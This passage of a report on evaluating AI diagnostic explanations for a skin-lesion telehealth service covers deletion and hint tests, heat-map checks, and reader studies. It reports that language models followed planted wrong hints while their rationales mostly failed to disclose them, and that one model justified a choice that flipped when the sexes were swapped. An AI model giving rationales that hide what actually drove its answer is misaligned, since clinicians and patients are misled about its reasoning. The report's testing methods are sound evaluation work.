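On average, 10% to 12% of deletions changed the answer, a figure the researchers call causal density. They also calculated a damage rate (how often a deletion spoiled a correct answer) and a rescue rate (how often one corrected a wrong answer). Subtracting the rescue rate from the damage rate gave a negative result for all three models. This doesn't show that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, as the researchers inferred, because the two rates apply to different sets of answers. ChatGPT had 92 correct answers, with a damage rate of 5%, and 8 wrong ones, with a rescue rate of 31%, so for every 100 questions a deletion spoiled about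 4.6 answers and rescued about 2.5. For Claude, the study reports an average accuracy loss of one point in its text but eight in its results table, and the damage and rescue rates agree with the table.

The service can learn more from deletion tests by removing all the cited features together. If the assistant still returns melanoma without the asymmetry, the notch and the colours, something else is producing the answer. The service should also remove features that the rationale does not cite. If deleting a cited feature changes 15 answers in 100 and deleting an uncited one changes 14, the rationale is hardly better than a random list of features.

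### Plant a misleading hint

A hint test measures whether a rationale discloses an influence the evaluator added. The service runs 100 lesion cases through an assistant that reads the patient's history, and records its answers. It then adds a line to each history that suggests a diagnosis the assistant did not give, such as "a friend thinks this is just an age spot", and runs the cases again. Suppose 30 answers switch to the friend's suggestion, and the rationale mentions the friend in 6 of them. The disclosure rate is 6/30, or 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 37%.

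The disclosure rate alone can mislead a buyer. If a rival assistant switches 5 answers per 100 cases and mentions the friend in 1 of them, its disclosure rate is also 20%, but it has 4 undisclosed switches, compared with 24 for the first assistant. A comparison should include the disclosure rate, the number of undisclosed switches, and the number of answers that switch when the service reruns the cases without a hint. For a classifier that sees only the photograph, the equivalent hint is a ring of purple ink around a harmless mole.

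Afolabi and colleagues gave the models a blunt hint that a particular option was the correct answer. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's rationales almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its rationale mentioned it. An assistant can therefore disclose a bad influence and be just as likely to give a wrong answer. A model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is B" as an instruction, so a hint worded as a friend's opinion is a fairer test of what happens in a clinic.

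They also tested a subtler influence, the position of the right answer. The models saw three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question in which it was a different option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No rationale mentioned position, but position had hardly affected the answers. Xu, Gao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they shuffled the options for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. Such a large drop from reordering alone needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

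Zaman and Srivastava (2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since any short text leaves out most of what influenced the answer but may be accurate in what it includes. To test this, they sampled the reasoning many times for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in formatting, extra samples hardly helped. The distinction is sound as a matter of definition, but it does little for a practitioner, who reads one rationale rather than 16. If the hint decided the answer, leaving it out is a serious omission, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

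The result also depends heavily on which text the evaluator checks. Many current models write long private reasoning before the answer, and a product may show only the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in 498 questions for 12 openly available models and searched both texts for acknowledgement of them. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning and about 28.6% in their answers. A vendor could quote the higher figure in good faith while clinicians see only the answers, so the service should score the text that will appear on its screens. It should also have a person check a sample of the scoring, because three automatic methods gave disclosure rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 responses.

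### Checks for heat maps

A heat map is meant to show which regions of an image mattered most to the classifier, and an evaluator can test it by removing regions. In a deletion test, the software divides the image into patches, blanks them out in order, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence drops quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so confidence should rise quickly. The area under the confidence curve summarises each test.

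The result can be interpreted only by comparing it with the result of removing patches at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heat-map methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Removing patches from the network's calculations altogether gave a deletion score of 0.512 for random removal and 0.336 for Grad-CAM, the method described earlier, where lower is better. Painting the patches black instead gave 0.355 and 0.347, which is practically a tie. A black square is so unlike anything in a normal scan that it can disrupt the classifier wherever it is placed. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to better classifiers, but the problem with black squares probably does.

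Deletion can also penalise a more precise map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) presents a method for making finer heat maps, which did worse on deletion than most other methods on brain scans. Deletion guided by a finer map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid blob.

Another check tests whether the map depends on the classifier. The developer replaces the network's trained settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and draws the map again. This removes what the network learned about moles, so the new map should look quite different. If it still outlines the mole neatly, the method is picking out edges in the photograph and would do so for any classifier. A buyer usually cannot run this check but can ask the vendor for the result.

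Many vendors won't have tested whether their system's explanations reflect how it reached its answers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, of which 27 evaluated their explanations only qualitatively. Just two used ablation, which means removing something to see what changes.

The service can test the ruler's effect without artificial patches by photographing the forearm mole again with the ruler removed. If B's melanoma score falls from 82% to 45%, the ruler mattered, and B's heat map, which extended onto it, was faithful in that respect. The service can run the same test on A, which has no heat map. If A's score falls as far, its rationale about the notch and the colours left out a major cause of the answer. By having fifty patients each take one photograph with a ruler and one without, the service could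 check whether this happens regularly, without the vendor's help.

### Does it matter, if the reader can check the reasons?

Someone might accept all of this and still doubt that it matters to a clinician. If the rationale mentions a notch in the lower edge, the clinician can look for it. A true reason for referral remains true whether the classifier used it or another model added it later. Nobody rejects a mathematical proof because its author first guessed the result. On this view, a buyer should care much more about whether readers can check the reasons than about where the reasons came from.

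The critics' strictest standard is too demanding. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would simply be the model, so any added explanation must be wrong somewhere. But every summary is inexact in this way. A practitioner deciding about one mole needs the claims about that mole to be correct, and can do without an exact account of the model's arithmetic.

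The objection is strong when readers can see the facts and know what they mean. A potassium result, a drug interaction or a notch in a clear photograph can all be checked in seconds. The objection is weaker for a remote reviewer, who cannot confirm that a mole has grown, and weaker still for patients. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy and Claude 3.65, but the laypeople found them almost equally trustworthy, at 3.98 and 3.91. The raters could not see what had caused an answer, so their ratings measure plausibility, but they suggest that checking takes knowledge many readers lack. Checking also takes time, and experiments with readers are needed to find out whether practitioners use their chance to catch errors.

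A rationale can cite only true findings and still omit one that counts against the diagnosis. Even a perfect check of the cited findings would not reveal the omission. A reader can guard against this by examining the patient independently, but then the explanation has not saved much work.

Checking one case also reveals little about the next. Suppose A's classifier finds 95% of melanomas photographed beside a ruler and 60% of the others. In a vendor's test set where 90% of the photographs include a ruler, it finds 91.5% of melanomas. If only 20% of the service's patients use a ruler, it finds 67%. Before the launch, practitioners could have checked the rationale for every correctly detected melanoma and found every word true, with no warning that the detection rate would fall.

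Mayne and colleagues built a measure around this ability to predict. They showed other models a system's answer to one case and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, which included heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations therefore carry some information about how a system will behave, but 5% to 15% were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. A system's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model, even a stronger one, which counts against A's design. However, the test used yes-or-no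 questions, fewer than half of them medical, and gave the facts of each case in words, whereas A works from photographs.

Bias is hard to find by checking explanations one at a time. An assistant might refer a man and reassure a woman with the same mole, and give each of them a rationale made up of true statements. A reader would have to compare the two cases to see the problem. In a non-medical test by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. This result was not typical, because misleading explanations were mostly no more common when sex, race or age changed than when they did not. A buyer still cannot tell from the rationales whether a particular assistant is an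 exception.

For a practitioner with one patient, an explanation that can be checked is often enough, even if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer. The service is choosing a system for thousands of patients it hasn't seen, so it needs to know what will make the system fail. It could learn this by testing the system's answers directly, without using its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that anyone who can run an edited prompt doesn't need to predict how the model will respond to it. They also found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the effect of an edit, so examining a model's internals is not yet a substitute for running the test.

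But direct tests require someone to think of the right edit, which a faithful explanation can suggest. The service thought of retaking the photograph because B's heat map highlighted the ruler, while A's rationale gave it no reason to try this.

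## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

B's heat map extends onto the ruler, but this protects patients only if practitioners notice the ruler and look again at the mole, and they may not. A's rationale may prompt a closer look even though it is unrelated to what the classifier responded to. To find out which product leads to better decisions, the service needs a reader study, in which people diagnose the same cases with and without the software's help.

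### What the practitioner and the software get right together

A practitioner using an assistant can reach the right diagnosis by accepting right advice, or by rejecting wrong advice and working out the answer without it. Their accuracy as a team is therefore

team accuracy = a × (correct when AI is right) + (1 − a) × (correct when AI is wrong)

where a is the software's own accuracy and the brackets hold the practitioner's accuracy in each kind of case.

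On the service's 200 lesions, A was right in 90% and B in 88%. Suppose that with either product, practitioners make the right diagnosis in 92% of the cases where the software is right. Suppose also that when the software is wrong, they make the right diagnosis in only 10% of cases with A, because its fluent rationale usually persuades them, and in 40% with B.

- A: 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 83.8%
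- B: 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 85.8%

Product B is less accurate than product A, but the service makes about 20 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients with B. The service would do equally well with either product if practitioners made the right diagnosis in about 24% of the cases that B gets wrong.

B could also lose its lead if practitioners doubted its right advice more often, since right advice is more than seven times as common as wrong advice. If B's technical factor names led practitioners to follow right advice 89% of the time instead of 92%, B's team would score 83.1% and A's team would be ahead again.

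Both teams do worse than the software would alone. Clinicians would have to correctly diagnose 72% of the cases that A gets wrong to match its 90% accuracy, and 59% of the cases that B gets wrong to match its 88%. Experiments often find that such teams do worse than the software alone.

An overall agreement rate does not show whether people follow an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. If they reject exactly the wrong answers, their accuracy is 100%. If they follow all the wrong answers and reject half of the right ones, their accuracy is 33.3%.

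A rise in team accuracy also does not show that people have become better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right than when the assessments disagreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, and accuracy rose, as it tends to when people rely more on an AI that is usually right.

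B's screen could lead a practitioner to make the same mistake. Its heat map, factors and ranked list all come from one model, so treating them as three separate pieces of evidence for melanoma counts the same evidence three times.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two reasons why someone might follow an AI at the wrong times. They may misjudge how likely it is to be right, or they may judge that correctly but still choose poorly with the information they have. The service can address the misjudgment by telling practitioners how accurate the software is, but an explanation has to help them make better choices with that information.

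### Designing the study

The study needs one arm with no AI, one with the AI's answer only, and one with the answer and its explanation. Testing two products takes five arms, because both share the no-AI arm.

Without a trial arm that shows clinicians only the AI's answer, a vendor could credit the explanation with gains that came from the answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. Accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction and another 0.8 with the heat map, and the second increase could easily be chance.

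The no-AI arm is necessary because doctors also tend to misdiagnose the cases that software gets wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports 51 consultations in which the AI displayed a wrong suggestion. In 29 of them (56.9%), the physician made the same wrong diagnosis. The researchers also ran the software in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the physician made the same mistake in 19 (40.4%). The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better estimate of over-reliance than 56.9%, though with so few cases it could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

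A fourth kind of arm tests whether the content of the explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors and their weights in 10 cases without telling the clinicians. The service could do the same with B's weighted factors. If practitioners do as well with a shuffled list as with the real one, the content of the real list isn't helping them.

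The experiment has to include some wrong advice, and the service has to know how much. If all the advice is right, as it was in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the most persuasive explanation will score best. Wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

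The suggestions were wrong in 30% of those 40 cases, far more often than A or B. A test needs about this many errors to measure how practitioners respond to wrong advice, and the formula lets the service correct for the higher error rate. The service could sample lesions as it did for the rubric scoring, taking all 34 on which at least one assistant was wrong and a random 46 of the rest, each weighted 3.6. Of these 80 lesions, A is wrong on 20 and B on 24. The service would then measure practitioners' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice and put the results into the formula with the products' real accuracy. Practitioners who see errors this often may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the study probably overstates how many errors they would catch. Starting with a run of right answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, may reduce this bias.

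Suppose that 20 practitioners each read the 80 lesions once, 16 in each arm, with the arms rotated so that every lesion appears in every arm. That would give 80 readings in which A explains wrong advice and 96 in which B does, enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 40%. The sample is barely large enough for right advice. A measured 92% for B would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and more once the analysis allows for similarities among each practitioner's readings. Because a three-point drop would cancel B's advantage, the service would need more practitioners or more right-advice cases before trusting the comparison.

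### Recording the decision before and after

Clinicians should record a diagnosis both before and after they see the assistant's answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports this comparison for 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so wrong advice could account for at most 13.

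The same study shows that clinicians who reject an AI's recommendation can still reach the wrong diagnosis. Clinicians rejected the AI's answer in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. For example, a practitioner could reject "nevus" for a melanoma but diagnose seborrhoeic keratosis, and still miss the cancer. A study should therefore report how often practitioners follow right advice, how often they override wrong advice, and how often an override leads to the right diagnosis. The second half of the formula should count only overrides that lead to the right diagnosis, as a share of all wrong advice.

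Asking practitioners for a first diagnosis makes them think before they see the answer, and Mishra and colleagues cite research in which such extra steps reduced over-reliance. If the app shows A's answer as soon as the case opens, a study that collects a first diagnosis will make A look better than it would in practice. The service could ask half of the practitioners for a first diagnosis and show the other half the answer straight away, as the app would.

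The study should also record time, confidence and perceived helpfulness for each case. Confidence matters most when the diagnosis is wrong, because a practitioner who is sure that a melanoma is a nevus will not refer it to the dermatologist. Perceived helpfulness is worth comparing with performance, because clinicians can perform worse with explanations they rate as more helpful.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

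Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial of explanation formats, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to write their own diagnosis.

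The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a standard answer with one diagnosis and little or no explanation. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the output.

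| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Followed right advice | 81.2% to 90.1% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 90.8% to 94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

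The researchers report ranges because they counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best decisions, 7.2 points above the standard answer and 9.7 above the list. The list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed the list's wrong first diagnosis in 63.3% of cases where the explanation was correct and in 80.0% of cases where it was also wrong.

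Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. B's list of three could have the same effect, and so could requiring an explanation to name the most serious alternative and the finding against it. That requirement seems sensible, but GPT-4's lists also included reasons the alternatives were less likely, and radiologists still followed the wrong first choice. The service should test whether practitioners catch more errors when the explanation includes the alternative and the finding against it than when it doesn't.

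Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 itself more accurate (80%, against 75% for the standard answer), so some of the 7.2 points came from better advice, which weakens the case for the format. Step-by-step reasoning kept a significant advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally correct or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the differences were not significant. The researchers point out that this check discards the cases in which the format could have made the most difference. Even so, a buyer can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit would remain if two formats accompanied the same diagnoses.

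Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the standard answer (25.0% to 30.6%). They also followed right advice no less often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), which suggests they were not checking the steps. The gain over the standard answer seems to have come mainly from more accurate advice and from radiologists accepting more of it.

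The figures for wrong advice also depend on very few cases. At the accuracy rates in the table, GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the standard answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. One or two tempting wrong diagnoses could account for much of the gap between 30% and 80%, and GPT-4 was not wrong on the same cases in every format.

The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey would not have revealed the difference in their decisions. Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 working alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The model dates from early 2024. With a more accurate one, the list might do less harm because radiologists would have fewer wrong first choices to follow.

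Other research has found the same gap between the model's performance and the team's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and those without had 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) attributes part of the problem to people rarely changing their minds when the AI is right and they disagree with it. Across ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time, accuracy was higher when the person and the AI judged separately and a second person settled disagreements. The telehealth service already has a dermatologist for doubtful cases, so it could test this arrangement as another arm. If the arrangement catches more errors than either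 product's explanations do, explanation quality matters less in choosing between the products.

### Heat maps and text when the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether clinicians act on an explanation that highlights something irrelevant. The researchers randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

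Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with explanations, about a fifth less. That difference was not significant, and its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with explanations.

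The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These clues did little to help the clinicians, which counts against B because the ruler in its heat map is a similar clue. A short explanation of what a highlighted ruler means might help, and the service can test that too.

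*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 chest X-rays, for which the AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was.

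Average accuracy across all the images was about the same in the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants with text were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Text was most misleading when it was mostly correct but accompanied a wrong finding. Participants then agreed with the AI about ten points more often than with no explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps because they accepted the advice anyway.

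This is one reason to be wary of high rubric scores on wrong diagnoses, since an accurate description of the X-ray or the mole can make the error harder to catch. It is a better sign if explanations get worse when the diagnosis is wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that when explanation quality did track the correctness of the advice, text with a heat map led to better decisions than text alone (by 7.1 points) or a heat map alone (by 4.5 points).

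Participants still ranked the written explanations first on average and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although it was the same AI. The practitioners who preferred A's rationale may have made the same mistake.

The experiment also gives a more realistic estimate of B's possible advantage. If practitioners using B caught 16% of errors and those using A caught 10%, a gap of about six points, B's team would score 82.9% and A's 83.8%. B's team would need to catch at least 24% to match A's, and the 40% in the earlier example was an assumption. The two assistants differ little in the time they take to use. Participants took 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 42.8 with text. Over 40 cases, text would add less than five minutes compared with no explanation.

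### More detail and different readers

More explanation does not reliably help clinicians. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without AI, then ten with the AI's answer, ten with the probability of each class, ten with those probabilities and the tumour's estimated position, and ten with low- and high-confidence outlines of the tumour.

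Clinicians were more accurate with every version of the AI than without it. Showing probabilities made no difference compared with showing the answer alone, but accuracy was 7.3 points lower when the display added the tumour's position and 6.8 points lower with the most detailed version. The clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand and took longer over it. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between versions.

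The decline is hard to interpret because the conditions came in a fixed order. Clinicians always saw the most detailed explanations last, after judging 40 images, so fatigue or a harder final set could have caused the decline. Kayser and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the order. Until someone repeats the study in random order, the study is weak evidence that B's extra panels do harm, but it is a good reason to test them one at a time.

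Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with the model's training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

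The ten clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing them and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages, so the explanations never led them to catch an error. Some clinicians became less accurate with explanations, and their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which ones.

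Their confidence rose slightly but significantly at each stage, including the last, where accuracy did not clearly improve. Those who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, unlike the participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, who rated text the most useful format when it was not. A buyer therefore can't judge performance by how helpful practitioners find the explanations, and should look at each practitioner's results as well as the average. If two of the service's ten practitioners accept everything the software proposes, their cases may need a second reviewer, whichever product the service buys.

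### Whether experience corrects the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that suggest physicians may not learn from their patients' outcomes where an AI goes wrong. The experiments concerned treatment, and neither included explanations. In each, physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but both groups responded to it identically. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

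In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. After 60 patients, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The physicians rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

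The physicians saw every outcome, but the label had already shaped whom they treated and what they expected to see. They also had no other information to rely on, since the disease and the drug were imaginary. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in those circumstances. In dermatology, a practitioner who knows moles has more clues, and so has grounds for disagreeing with a label, which these physicians did not have.

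The telehealth service gets worse feedback than the physicians did. They learned every patient's outcome within seconds, whether or not they had given the drug. A practitioner who accepts the assistant's label of "nevus" for a melanoma doesn't order a biopsy, and may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever. To learn how often this happens, the service could ask a dermatologist to re-examine a random sample of the moles that the assistant labelled harmless, including those on which the practitioner agreed.

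## Testing explanations with patients and the public

The telehealth service sends each patient a message that can include the explanation, so it also has to test explanations on people with no medical training. An explanation can do well in a reader study because the clinicians noticed when it was wrong, but patients reading the same text would have to notice the errors themselves. Many people never involve a clinician. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people used AI chatbots for physical or mental health advice.

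### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues tested their four versions of a skin assistant on both kinds of reader. They posted a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 with the same main figures. The 623 lay participants learned the ABCDE checklist and then judged 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus, once with the assistant and once without it. Half showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the assistant was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant.

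With the assistant, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, which is still below the 83.3% that the assistant scored alone. The changes, in percentage points, depended on what participants saw:

| Display | All photographs | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
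| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the assistant was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The explanations made people follow the assistant more often, but did not help them recognise its mistakes. The extra harm from written explanations is less certain than it looks in the table, because each participant saw only two wrong answers. After statistical adjustment, the harm was 4.8 points greater with written explanations than with the answer alone, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

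Written explanations come out best overall because the assistant was usually right. If a is the assistant's accuracy, the change in participants' accuracy with written explanations is

change = a × 13.4 − (1 − a) × 21.1

At 83.3% accuracy, this gives the 7.7 points in the table. The same calculation for the answer alone shows that written explanations do better on average than the answer alone when the assistant is right more than about 58% of the time. Almost any vendor could therefore report an average gain from its written explanations.

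Suppose 1,000 lay people each used an assistant as accurate as A, which is right 90% of the time, for one case. With written explanations instead of the answer alone, they would make about 43 more correct decisions on the 900 cases the assistant gets right, and six or seven fewer on the 100 it gets wrong. Explanations would therefore help overall if all errors were equally serious. But if the extra errors were all missed melanomas, the extra correct decisions all avoided false alarms, and one missed melanoma was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the harm would outweigh the benefit by 65 to 43.

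The experiment's overall gain also came mostly from harmless moles (nevi), on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

Someone who shows a mole to a general-purpose chatbot may get worse answers than these participants did. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 biopsied lesions and asked them to choose among six diagnoses for each. The two models were right on 84 and 85, or about 42%. A 2015 image network that Lynch had trained further on skin images was right on 125. Both chatbots called one invasive melanoma a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged. Each lesion had worried a clinician enough to biopsy it, so the chatbots would probably do better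 on everyday moles.

### Why the wrong answers were convincing

Three dermatologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. When the assistant was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did, and by 9.2 points more than similar photographs. Lay participants accepted the written explanations without judging how good they were. According to Zewe, they even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

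The dermatologists agreed only modestly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. Some explanations in the "poor" group may therefore have been good, and vice versa, which would make any real effect of quality harder to detect.

Better medical content might not have protected the participants. GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations, rarely described a sign that was absent. More often it cited a melanoma criterion that the lesion met only partly or unclearly. For one dysplastic nevus that the classifier had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A harmless irregular mole can fit that description, so the sentence might pass a rubric and still mislead a patient.

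When the assistant was wrong, written explanations also made lay participants' confidence match their accuracy less closely. A patient who is wrongly sure that a mole is harmless has little reason to get a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues suggest that products for the public might use similar photographs instead of written explanations, because comparing pictures takes active effort. Their results give the idea limited support. When the assistant was wrong, similar photographs did less harm than written explanations but more than the answer alone. The photographs all carried the predicted label, so showing the closest melanoma beside the closest nevus would be a better test.

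### Physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of entering up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The assistant was correct about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers had selected the photographs. The underlying classifier averaged 47.8% across the four main conditions.

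Without the assistant, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. Accuracy improved by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the assistant's answer alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, and the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.

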